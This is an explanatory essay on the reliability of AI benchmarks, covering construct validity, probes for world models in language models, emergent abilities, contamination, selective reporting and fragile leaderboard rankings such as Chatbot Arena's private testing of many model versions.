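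These figures are poor, but two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). A benchmark can also be valid even if its makers never argued that it was. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, therefore go too far when they conclude from the lack of validation that many benchmarks are "largely useless".

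It's also unclear how much of this is due to loose goals, because the percentages describe all 445 benchmarks together. The critics need to know whether benchmarks with contested definitions have worse samples and fewer statistical tests than those with agreed ones, and somebody could check this using the reviewers' data. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) gathered about 100 papers criticising benchmarks, almost 55% of them from 2023 or later. That shows the worry is spreading, but it can't show how common the faults are, because the review selected papers for being critical.

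As a remedy, Bean and colleagues propose a checklist. Benchmark makers should define the ability they are testing, avoid measuring other abilities, choose representative questions, acknowledge the limits of any data they reuse, prepare for contamination, use statistics, study the errors, and explain why the test is valid. The limits of reused data, for example, can be easy to miss. If a maths benchmark is built from an exam that pupils sit without calculators, the examiners will have picked numbers that make the sums easy, so the benchmark won't test how well a model handles awkward ones.

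Researchers can define an ability for one purpose without settling what the word means for everybody. Branford and Kraft describe an approach by Wallach and colleagues, who start from the various things people mean by a term, choose one precise meaning for a stated purpose, and then design the test. An engineer might want to know whether a model can do the sums in her application, while a psychologist might want to know whether it does maths the way people do. Both are interested in "mathematical ability", but they should use different tests.

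### What correlated scores show

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, which gives defenders of benchmarks a good reply to much of this criticism. If a model that does well on one convenient collection of tasks usually does well on others, the choice of collection matters less.

Models' scores on different tasks are strongly correlated. Kearns (2025) describes several studies of this in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Burnell and colleagues compared 29 models on 34 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Ilić and Gignac found 0.73 across 591 models. A single factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in their scores, and they called it "Artificial General Ability" after the general factor that psychologists find in human test scores.

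The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, makes practical use of this pattern. It combines many benchmarks into one number with a formula much like those that exam boards use:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch's software finds the values that best fit all the known scores. This lets us compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models connect the tests. Harder benchmarks can also replace ones that have become too easy without breaking the scale. But each model gets only one C, so the index depends on the assumption that a single number summarizes a model's ability well, and a high value can't show that this assumption is true.

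A common factor is useful for prediction, but it doesn't show why the measures are correlated. Among schoolchildren of all ages, shoe size and spelling ability are correlated because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. Comparing children of the same age would show that the correlation comes from age rather than from a single underlying ability.

Bigger language models, meaning those with more parameters (the adjustable values set by training), tend to do better at nearly everything. Kearns, who also worked on the review of 445 benchmarks, compares this to the effect of age in children. When Kearns ran a standard analysis of 4,395 models' scores on 19 kinds of puzzle, one general factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the puzzles shared. Kearns then built a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences several separate abilities, and these influence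 the scores along an S-shaped curve. No single factor dominated in this analysis, and the three largest accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concluded that the general factor had been little more than a proxy for size.

The numbers don't quite support that. Size accounted for a little under half of the variation in the dominant factor. When Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation between puzzles fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still substantial. The dominant factor also split up in almost the same way when Kearns used the S-shaped curve without size, so the curve seems to account for most of the split. Kearns's model predicted scores on unseen puzzles somewhat better than a rival method, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant. Size is clearly part of the explanation for the common factor, but other causes may well contribute, such as better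 training data or developers who prepare their models for all the popular tests at once.

Strong correlations between different tests also make it harder to claim that a model has a particular ability. If scores on a maths test predict scores on a history quiz as well as they predict scores on another maths test, there is little reason to say that the maths tests measure mathematical ability rather than general skill at taking tests. Researchers who say that a model "can reason" need to show that scores on reasoning tests correlate with each other (which psychologists call convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of other things (discriminant validity). Stronger evidence for one general factor makes it harder to meet both conditions.

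Freiesleben would therefore have researchers start with a map of how an ability should relate to particular tasks and to other abilities, which psychologists call a nomological network, before they write any questions. For reasoning, he would begin with the leading theory of human intelligence, on which the thirty-three researchers also based their definition of AGI. A network based on it might predict that models good at reasoning will have good working memory, and that reasoning will be unrelated to emotional intelligence. Researchers would then test many models to see whether the scores match the predictions.

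If the scores don't match the theory, either the tests are bad or the theory is wrong, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because benchmark design is immature. He admits that a theory of human minds may not suit language models, and that two researchers with different networks mean different things by "reasoning". Even a perfect match wouldn't prove that anything inside the model corresponds to reasoning in people. But checking for a match would make the claim that a model can reason falsifiable.

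### Getting it right once and getting it right every time

Average scores can also hide the difference between a model that can do something and one that does it reliably. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and 18 models were tested on them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

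Some of that fall is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89). The results also don't show how often these models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues chose these easy tasks partly for "Shock Value", meaning that it would be surprising to see a leading model fail. But the errors were concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less there than with text. A weakness like that would not show up in a single index of general capability.

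Both figures are accurate, and which one matters depends on the question. Someone who wonders whether a machine could ever count mugs wants the result of a single try. A pharmacist who wants a machine to count pills cares much more about consistency. Anyone building a benchmark for "visual understanding" has to choose between the two figures, because the term is too vague to determine which one to use.

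## Experiments without the right comparison

A researcher who has chosen a test still has to rule out more mundane explanations of the result. Suppose a man believes that his dog understands English, because it runs to the door whenever he says "walk". The dog may simply recognise an excited tone of voice, which the man could check by saying "cabbage" in the same tone. Statisticians call the mundane explanation the null hypothesis. But if the man hasn't decided what he means by "understands", he can't tell which explanations he needs to rule out, and he can keep his belief even if the dog also runs to the door for "cabbage", by saying that it understood what he meant.

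We can express the strength of a piece of evidence as a ratio:

probability of the result if the claim is true ÷ probability of the result if the claim is false

If the dog is just as likely to run to the door either way, the ratio is 1 and the man has learned nothing. With a loose claim, nobody can estimate the second probability, which is how likely the result would be if the claim were false. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) complain in *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* that researchers often ignore this probability. These researchers ask whether a result fits their claim, and test the claim against a null hypothesis so weak that almost any result would be enough to reject it.

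### A map inside a language model

Their main example was a claim about "world models". The term usually means a system's internal representation of how some part of the world is arranged, not just of which words go together. There is no agreed rule for how much structure it needs.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world from Llama-2, a family of language models made by Meta. They gave the models the names of 39,585 places, one at a time. For each name, a model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. The smallest model they used has 4,096 numbers in each list. A linear probe predicts something from such a list by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results:

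predicted latitude = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆a₄₀₉₆

An estate agent who values a house at so much per bedroom plus so much per square metre is using the same kind of formula. Gurnee and Tegmark found the weights that worked best on some of the places, with a penalty for large weights to discourage memorising, and then tried the probe on the others. They measured its success with R²:

R² = 1 − (the probe's squared errors ÷ the squared errors from always guessing the average)

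The largest model reached 0.91 for places around the world and 0.84 for the years historical figures died, but only 0.36 for places in New York City. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models have the "basic ingredients of a world model".

The researchers had considered a less interesting explanation, that a model might record only which country each place is in. The probe could then learn where the countries are from the coordinates the researchers gave it, and put every place in the middle of its country. To test this, they left out one country at a time when fitting the probe. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so random guessing would score 0.5. The largest model's error rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right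 direction but at the wrong distance, and the researchers called this only "weak evidence" that the model itself represented space.

### A map from an untrained network

Altmeyer and colleagues wanted to show how easily a map can appear. They took the places on Gurnee and Tegmark's list that are in the ten top-ranked football countries, and mixed each place's true coordinates half and half with random noise. They fed these noisy coordinates, along with many irrelevant random numbers, into a small, untrained neural network. A linear probe on the network's activations still produced a rough map of places that weren't used to fit the probe.

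Altmeyer and colleagues justified putting the coordinates in their network's input by pointing out that Llama-2 had been trained on huge amounts of text, including Wikipedia, which probably contained coordinates or things closely correlated with them. But when Gurnee and Tegmark tested Llama-2, they gave it only names. The letters of "Lyon" don't reveal its latitude, so the model must have learned the connection in training. Altmeyer and colleagues' network had learned nothing, but its input already contained the coordinates with some noise added. The noise was typically only a few degrees, so the input was enough to locate a place fairly well.

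Their experiment therefore shows that a probe can read out information that is already there. This is a good warning about probes, but it doesn't show that the finding about Llama-2 is trivial. To show that, they would have had to give an untrained network the names alone and still get a map. Their claim that a successful probe isn't evidence of AGI is better supported, though Gurnee and Tegmark had claimed to find only some ingredients of a world model.

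Altmeyer and colleagues ran a better control on a different model, which other researchers had trained to classify statements by the US Federal Reserve. They fitted a probe that predicted inflation from the model's activations, then tested it on made-up sentences about numbers of birds. The probe predicted higher inflation when the number of birds rose and lower inflation when it fell, although the effect was somewhat smaller than for sentences about prices. It was evidently responding at least partly to talk of things going up and down.

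### What later controls found

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a control closer to the missing one. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found apparent responses in the salmon's brain because it made many comparisons without correcting for them. The equivalent control in AI is to run the whole analysis on a network that can't have the mechanism in question and check whether the analysis still finds it.

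For the map, the researchers used Gurnee and Tegmark's places and Pythia-160m, a very small language model. They kept the model's starting vectors (a list of numbers for each word or part of a word) and replaced the weights in all later layers with random ones, 100 times over. The starting vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers lowered it to about 0.38. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was far too large to be luck. Training had therefore added something, but a good deal of the map was available before the model had processed the name.

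This comparison separates the information already in the starting word vectors from what the model computes from them. Gurnee and Tegmark's headline figure combined the two. The network isn't fully untrained, because the starting vectors came from training.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, went further and replaced the language model with older word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. He averaged the vectors of the words in each name, so the results don't reflect word order or context. Probes on these averages reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for the coordinates of Gurnee and Tegmark's places, against about 0.87 for the smallest Llama-2 model. The vectors of eastern places tended to be closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt", and the vectors of western places to those of American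 university names. Both associations help a probe guess the longitude, though neither is a coordinate.

An average of word vectors can't distinguish two places with the same name, so Barenholtz also tried vectors computed for individual Wikipedia articles. These scored 0.79, compared with about 0.90 for Llama-2 on the same places. For the year in which historical figures died, the article vectors did about as well as Llama-2. They had some unfair advantage, because somebody had already matched each name to the right article, and Gurnee and Tegmark had drawn their places from Wikipedia. Llama-2 was also much more precise, with half its predictions within 758 km of the right place, compared with 2,448 km for the article vectors.

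Barenholtz's most telling comparison was with someone who knows only which country each place is in and always guesses the average position of places in that country. These guesses would have an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, which is better than Llama-2's largest model. A high R² therefore doesn't show that a model has a map rather than a list of countries. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predictions and the true positions was weak (0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude), but it was almost zero for ordinary word vectors. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every method did worse than guessing the average.

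The explanation that these models have only learned word associations is much stronger now than it looked in 2023, but it isn't proven. Barenholtz tested nothing larger than the smallest Llama-2 model, and says his results don't show that language models lack world models. To settle whether a model has more than word associations, researchers need cases in which the associations point to the wrong place. They could invent a town with a Spanish name, describe it as two hours' drive north of Lyon, and see where the probe puts it. The control would be word vectors for the same description, which should shift the town's predicted location towards Spain.

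### Whether the model uses the map

Even a perfect probe would show only that the information is present in the model's activations, not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's answers change as they would if it were using a map.

In *More than Correlation*, Chen and colleagues (2023) pushed models' activations for a city away from its correct coordinates, and the models became worse at naming the city's country. Pushing the activations towards the correct coordinates didn't help much. Williams (2025) notes in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that they pushed only along directions that matched real geography. An equally large push in an unrelated direction might have lowered the models' accuracy just as much.

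The most thorough test used a much simpler model. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict the next turn in taxi rides through Manhattan. The most accurate one chose legal turns 99% of the time, but the street map they reconstructed from its routes was tangled, and they concluded that the model was very far from having recovered the real map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same model and found an accurate map. They could read off which junction the taxi was at, and the coordinates they recovered for junctions had an R² of 0.988, compared with about 0.5 for an untrained network of the same design.

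Beckmann and colleagues also edited the model's record of where the taxi was, replacing the junction with a neighbouring one. The model then chose the move that would be right from the neighbouring junction in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they inserted a random junction and none without the edit. They traced the tangled routes to interference between the stored junctions, which made the model lose its place on unusually long and difficult rides. Concluding that a model lacks an ability requires controls too. Vafa and colleagues had shown that the model navigated unreliably, but they had not ruled out that it had a good map and used it badly.

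We can learn little about Llama-2 from the Manhattan result, since a city grid is far simpler than everything people write about. The result also depended on the training data. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify fewer than a fifth of the junctions in models trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes instead of random ones. But they made progress partly by testing separately whether a model represented streets, tracked its position and had a sense of direction, instead of asking whether it "has a world model".

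The original paper lacked a control even though its task, predicting latitude, was precise, so the omission didn't require a vague goal. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had already suggested checking whether a probe could learn arbitrary labels as easily as real ones. Gurnee and Tegmark also knew of earlier work that had found geography in word vectors, but thought it too small and its results too weak to matter. The vague term probably helped the paper go viral afterwards. It probably would not have done so if it had claimed only that "we can predict a town's position from a model's activations about as well as if we knew its country."

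### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it. Their examples included answering questions in Persian, unscrambling words, and adding and subtracting three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on the arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply. If abilities can appear without warning, nobody can predict what the next model will be able to do.

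Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, suggested that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right |
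|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

The model improves steadily in the left-hand column, but a researcher who gives no credit for partly correct answers sees almost no improvement and then a rapid rise. The missing comparison is a second way of scoring the same answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for partly correct sums, performance rose gradually as the models grew. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage of a sudden jump "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

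That claim is too strong. Wei and colleagues had already warned that all-or-nothing scoring could disguise gradual progress, and on six of their tasks they found that a smoother measure improved while the ordinary scores were still flat. But they also pointed out that some jumps occurred in multiple-choice tests, which have no partly correct answers to ignore. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined two large multiple-choice benchmarks with smoother measures, including the probability that the model gave to the correct option. Performance still began to improve only after the model's general error in predicting text had fallen below a certain level.

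The definition of a jump matters as well. Schaeffer and colleagues found that most of the measures in a large collection of benchmarks never showed emergence, but *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, disputes their test for emergence. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, most people would call that a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues' formula divides the total rise (85 points) by a typical step (10 points), and the result, 8.5, is too low to count as emergence.

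Later experiments have also found sudden changes on continuous measures. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that when small models were trained to add from different random starting settings, their results fell into two clusters even on a continuous score. A graph with only one training run per size may therefore show a jump, or miss one, partly by luck. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports several continuous measures changing abruptly together during training. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*, a general account of the field, still described the suddenness of emergence as contested.

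The evidence suggests that some famous jumps came largely from the scoring and that others probably didn't. All-or-nothing scoring can be reasonable, because someone adding up a bill has little use for a sum with four correct digits out of five. Researchers make a mistake when they treat a jump in the score as a sudden change inside the model.

Arithmetic is about as precise a goal as AI research has, so this error didn't require a loose one either. Looseness did have some influence, though, because Wei and colleagues' definition depends on whether an ability is "present" in a small model, and they don't say what would make it present. Each side could be right in its own sense of the word, since the ability was there all along if getting most of the digits right counts as adding a bit, but not if adding means getting the whole answer right.

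### A puzzle solver inspired by the brain

In 2025 the company Sapient Intelligence released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a network with only 27 million parameters. The company reported a score of about 40% on ARC-AGI-1, the first of the ARC Prize puzzle benchmarks, which was higher than the scores of some much larger language models. It attributed the result to a brain-inspired design in which a slow module handled planning and a fast one handled details, and presented it as a step towards general-purpose reasoning.

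ARC Prize's team tested the model on hidden puzzles, where it scored 32%, which is still impressive for such a small network. The team then removed or replaced one part of the model at a time. When they replaced the two modules with an ordinary network of similar size, the score came within about five percentage points of the original. The model also repeatedly fed its answer back in and tried to improve it, and this less advertised part mattered much more. A single round of it raised the score by 13 points compared with none.

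Sapient did not compare its hierarchical network with an ordinary one inside the same loop of repeated improvement, so it showed that the whole system worked but not that the hierarchy was the reason. Later in 2025 a researcher at Samsung dropped the hierarchy, kept the repeated improvement, and got a higher score with an even smaller network.

John Pierce complained of the same fault in speech research in 1969. It can occur even when the goal is precise. The puzzles have correct answers, and a company could just as easily credit the wrong component of a program that identifies dogs. But a brain-inspired "hierarchical reasoning model" attracts more attention than a small network that checks its answers several times, and the first description is based on the component that mattered least.

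### Questions the models had already seen

Testing for contamination requires comparing a model's scores on the existing test with its scores on a new test of the same difficulty. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, wrote GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new school maths problems designed to match those in GSM8K.

Some models' scores fell by up to eight percentage points. With two tests of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about three points. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's questions word for word also tended to have larger gaps, as we would expect if they had memorised some of them. Contamination had exaggerated the models' ability, but most of that ability was real, since the best models of the time showed little or no drop and even those with large gaps could solve many of the new problems.

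SWE-bench Verified had worse problems. It contains 500 real tasks from open-source software projects, and a model succeeds at a task if its code changes pass automatic tests. OpenAI helped select the tasks in 2024, but in February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on them and advised other developers to do the same. Its staff had examined 138 tasks that one of its models often failed, and found serious faults in the tests or instructions of 59% of them. Some tests rejected working solutions. The faulty tasks made up about 16% of the benchmark, and the best models were failing about 20% of it, so much of the apparent room for improvement may not have been real.

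OpenAI also found that leading models, including its own, could recall details of some tasks or even the original programmers' solutions, both of which were on the public internet. A higher score could therefore mean that a new model was better at programming or that it had seen more of the answers, and researchers couldn't tell which from the benchmark alone.

The goal here was very precise. Contamination happens because developers train models on enormous amounts of public text and rarely know everything it contains. Vague language affects only the description of the result. "Our model is better at software engineering" sounds much more impressive than "our model passes more of these 500 tests", and a customer can't easily check the broader claim.

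There is some evidence that precise goals don't make researchers careful about comparisons in general. In *Questionable Practices in Methodological Deep Learning Research*, Trosten read ten highly cited papers from a leading computer-vision conference, where researchers typically score new methods on well-known benchmarks. None gave any measure of uncertainty or tested whether the improvement might be due to chance. The sample was small and judged by one reader, and Trosten had no matching set of papers about "reasoning" or "understanding".

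## Many chances to win: selective reporting and fragile rankings

A method that is no better than its rival will still win some comparisons by luck. If a researcher runs ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false win, her chance of at least one false win is about 40%:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

If she publishes that win and leaves out the other nine tests, readers will think the chance of error was 5%. This is selective reporting, and it needn't be dishonest. After seeing the results, she may sincerely decide that the test she won was the most relevant. A loose goal such as better "language understanding" makes that decision easier to defend, because there are many tests to choose from. Someone who had promised a better way of recognising irises would have to report how well it recognises irises.

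### How many positive findings are true

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gave a formula for the share of positive findings that are true. He was writing mainly about medicine, but his reasoning applies wherever people test many ideas and publish the ones that seem to work. Let R be the ratio of true ideas to false ones among those that researchers test. Let α be the chance that a false idea passes the test and β the chance that a true one fails it, so that 1 − β is the test's power to detect a true idea. Then:

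share of positive findings that are true = (1 − β)R ÷ (R − βR + α)

Suppose researchers test 500 ideas for improving a program and 100 of them work, so R is 100 ÷ 400, or 0.25. With a power of 0.8, they detect 80 of the ideas that work. With α at the usual 0.05, 20 of the 400 useless ideas also pass. Of the 100 positive findings, 80 are true, a share of 0.80.

Ioannidis then added bias, u, which is the share of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive anyway. Choosing a flattering test after seeing the results is one way of doing this. The formula becomes:

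share of positive findings that are true = ([1 − β]R + uβR) ÷ (R + α − βR + u − uα + uβR)

If u is 0.3, the researchers also report success for 6 of the 20 working ideas they had missed, and for 114 of the 380 useless ideas that had failed. They now have 220 positive findings, of which 86 are true, so the share that are true falls to about 0.39.

Competition between teams can do as much damage even when no team is biased. Suppose ten teams each run one honest test of every idea, and people remember an idea if at least one team gets a positive result. Nearly all of the 100 good ideas will get one, but so will about 160 of the useless ones, so the share of remembered ideas that are good will be about 0.38.

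Ioannidis expected more bias in fields with greater freedom over "designs, definitions, outcomes, and analytical modes". Researchers who devise their own scale for schizophrenia, for example, have much more freedom over the outcome than researchers who count deaths. He mentioned AI methods as an example of still-experimental techniques for which people report only the best results. His argument gives the critics of loose goals good theoretical support, since a loose goal gives researchers freedom over definitions and outcomes. But he also expected findings to be less reliable where more money is at stake and more teams are competing. By that reasoning, we should expect unreliable findings in AI even if every goal were precisely defined.

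Raising u to 0.3 to represent a loose goal is only an illustration. Nobody seems to have measured u for AI papers with loose goals and comparable papers with sharp ones, and R is unknown too. In a reply to Ioannidis, Goodman and Greenland (2007) objected that his model allows even an excellent study to provide only modest evidence, which makes his argument that most findings are false partly circular. They agreed that false claims are more common than many people suspect, and their objection doesn't affect the simpler point that picking the best of many results exaggerates success.

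### Winning on average

A result is state of the art, or SOTA, if it is the best reported on a benchmark. Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, searched for the phrase in the abstracts of papers accepted at six major AI conferences from 2021 to 2025. It often appeared in more than 30% of a conference's abstracts, and at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, it appeared in more than 50% in 2021 and 2022. By 2025, only CVPR (41%) and the general AI conference AAAI (36%) were still above 30%. The search is a crude measure of SOTA claims because it included papers that mention the state of the art without claiming to have beaten it, and missed papers that claim "the best performance" instead.

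Many of these claims rest on an average over several tasks. An average can be misleading, as in this invented example:

| Task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 70 | 60 |
| Translation | 69 | 70 |
| Summarising | 74 | 75 |
| Programming | 79 | 80 |
| General knowledge | 64 | 65 |
| Average | 71.2 | 70.0 |

Model A scores 10 points higher than Model B on arithmetic and one point lower on each of the other four tasks. Its average is 1.2 points higher, so its makers could call it state of the art. But without arithmetic its average would be a point lower than Model B's, and someone who needs a translator would be better off with Model B.

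Oh proposes three checks on a claim like this. One is the effect size, which compares the average lead with how much the lead varies from task to task:

effect size = average lead ÷ standard deviation of the leads

Oh treats a ratio of up to 0.2 as negligible. Model A just passes, with 1.2 ÷ 4.9 ≈ 0.24. The second check is the win rate, the share of tasks on which the model with the higher average does better. It should be more than 60%, and Model A fails with 20%. The last check is the breakdown point, the smallest share of tasks that must be removed to wipe out the lead. It should be more than 20%, and Model A narrowly fails with exactly 20%, because removing one task is enough.

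Oh applied the checks to ten leaderboards (public rankings of systems by benchmark score), some from the same source, and compared every pair among up to 20 of the top models on each. In about 52% of the 1,702 comparisons, the model with the higher average failed at least one check.

A higher-ranked model can fail a check and still be better. It has three chances to fail, and the breakdown check is severe. On MMLU, for example, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, a model's lead counts as fragile if it disappears when the eleven subjects that favour the model most are removed. Many real leads would fail this check. Oh doesn't want passing to be a requirement, and suggests only that researchers describe a fragile lead more modestly, for example by saying that a model "ranks first on this benchmark".

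The differences between leaderboards don't fit the theory that loose goals are to blame. The two leaderboards for language models had some of the lowest rates of fragile comparisons, at 39% and 44%. The rates were 58% to 61% for predictions from tables of data, and 62% and 75% for forecasting series of numbers, such as electricity demand. The two forecasting rates come from the same models and data, but the higher one is for squared errors, which give a few large misses much more weight. Forecasting is a very precise goal, but its datasets come from very different sources, and a method that suits one may not suit another. This isn't a fair test of looseness, because the leaderboards also differ in how many tasks they have and how similar their models are, but it does show that a precise goal doesn't guarantee a robust ranking.

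The rankings were also more fragile near the top, where researchers are most likely to claim a win. Among the top ten models on MMLU, 53% of comparisons were fragile, compared with 20% among the top sixty. This is expected because the best models usually have similar scores, and the top two differed by less than 0.1 percentage points. It is still a good reason to be cautious about a new record.

Adding tasks sometimes makes a ranking more reliable. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026) compares ten models that classify recordings of brain activity. Rankings based on five of its 22 tasks typically had a correlation of 0.92 with the full ranking, but this ranged from 0.67 to 0.99 depending on the tasks. The number of model pairs that differed statistically significantly rose from 2 out of 45 with five tasks to 15 with all 22. On MMLU, by contrast, the share of fragile comparisons was 30% with seven subjects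 and 39% with all 57. Extra results do little to help rank models if they vary mainly because some tasks are harder than others, a problem that *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) describes in tests of AI agents.

### Choosing which tasks count

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Benchmark Lottery* how much a ranking can depend on the choice of tasks. They ranked about 55 models on every possible set of four of SuperGLUE's eight language tasks, 70 sets in all, and found six different winners. The ranked top three varied even more, with nearly 60 different versions.

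Most of the models never came first under any combination of four tasks, so the winner was not arbitrary. Most were also variants of the same basic design, so we would expect close results. But the loose goal does harm here, because researchers have not agreed how much each task matters to understanding language, and so nobody can say which of the six winners was best at it. If the goal were to translate a company's manuals, the company could tell researchers how often it needs each kind of translation, and they could weight the tasks accordingly.

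Researchers can remove much of this freedom without agreeing on what understanding is. Anyone who reports an official SuperGLUE score has to use all eight tasks, including those on which their model did badly. Dehghani and colleagues were more worried about fields without a standard set of tests, such as recommender systems, which suggest films or products. Researchers there can choose datasets and measures that suit their method, even though suggesting a film that someone will enjoy is a fairly narrow goal. The same can happen in forecasting. Oh cites Roque and colleagues (2025), who found that researchers could make a large share of forecasting methods look like the best just by choosing the right datasets.

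### Entering many versions and publishing one

Companies can also keep the test fixed and vary the model. Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by the organisation LMArena (now called Arena), asks members of the public to type a question, read the answers of two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. Arena then calculates a score for each model from the votes. The scale resembles the one that chess players use:

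chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

Voters should prefer A about 64% of the time if it leads by 100 points, and about 51% of the time if it leads by 10.

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a high score on this leaderboard for Llama 4 Maverick, but it had entered a different model from the one people could download. Meta's launch message did say that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417, but LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (both quoted in Willison, 2025). When LMArena tested the standard version, it came 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had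 used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder reported.

Voters preferred the customised version of Maverick to the standard one, so the gap between them wasn't luck. Taking the customised version's score as a measure of the standard model would be a mistake, but it is an easy one to make when a launch message mentions both in the same sentence.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had privately tested many versions of their models on Chatbot Arena. Meta tested 27 shortly before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. A company could see the scores of all its versions, release the best one, and leave the other scores unpublished.

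This gives a company an advantage even if all the versions are equally good. Every score contains some random error, because it depends on who happened to vote and what they asked. If the errors follow a bell curve, a company that reports only the best of ten equal versions will on average report a score about 1.5 standard deviations above the version's true level. The gain grows slowly with more versions, to about 2.0 standard deviations with 27 and 2.2 with 50.

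Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of a small model on the leaderboard. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, or a standard deviation of about 11, so the best of ten identical copies would score about 17 points too high. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. That gap may reflect a real difference as well as luck.

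LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly pointed out that the margins of error of the identical copies overlapped, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. But a company exploits that noise when it publishes only its best score. LMArena's stronger objection was that the effect is small. In its simulation, a company that tested 50 versions with 3,000 votes gained only about 11 points. Singh and colleagues had suggested much larger but inconsistent gains, about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena's estimate is more believable, because errors should be small after thousands of votes.

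LMArena also argued that the advantage disappears as new people vote. If a model's score was 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, 3,000 new votes of equal weight should cut the error to about 5.5 points on average. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned note on the simulation by Singh and colleagues, adds that choosing a lucky version is different from choosing a better one. If a company enters ten versions and one really is better, choosing that one is a good use of a benchmark.

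Readers can't tell how much of each there was. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first response didn't address the unpublished scores, which would help people judge how well a company builds useful models. Coming first after one attempt is more impressive than coming first after 27. Both sides had an interest in the dispute. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its product.

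LMArena later changed some of its rules. In July 2025 it gave more weight to votes on models that had appeared less often, which widened the margins of error and produced more ties, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. In September it began to label a score "preliminary" if the company had tested the model anonymously before release, until enough people had voted on the released model. This is a sensible way to correct for lucky scores, but Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to publish every score and to limit how many versions a company could test at once, perhaps to three. The April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still let companies test several versions and receive the results privately.

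A loose goal isn't needed to explain any of this. The leaderboard ranks models by which answers voters prefer, which is a clear criterion, and companies would have a reason to enter many versions of a model even if nobody thought the ranking measured intelligence. A loose goal matters when people treat a high rank as proof that a model is better in general, since voters may prefer a friendlier style or a longer answer.

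### Rankings that survived heavy reuse

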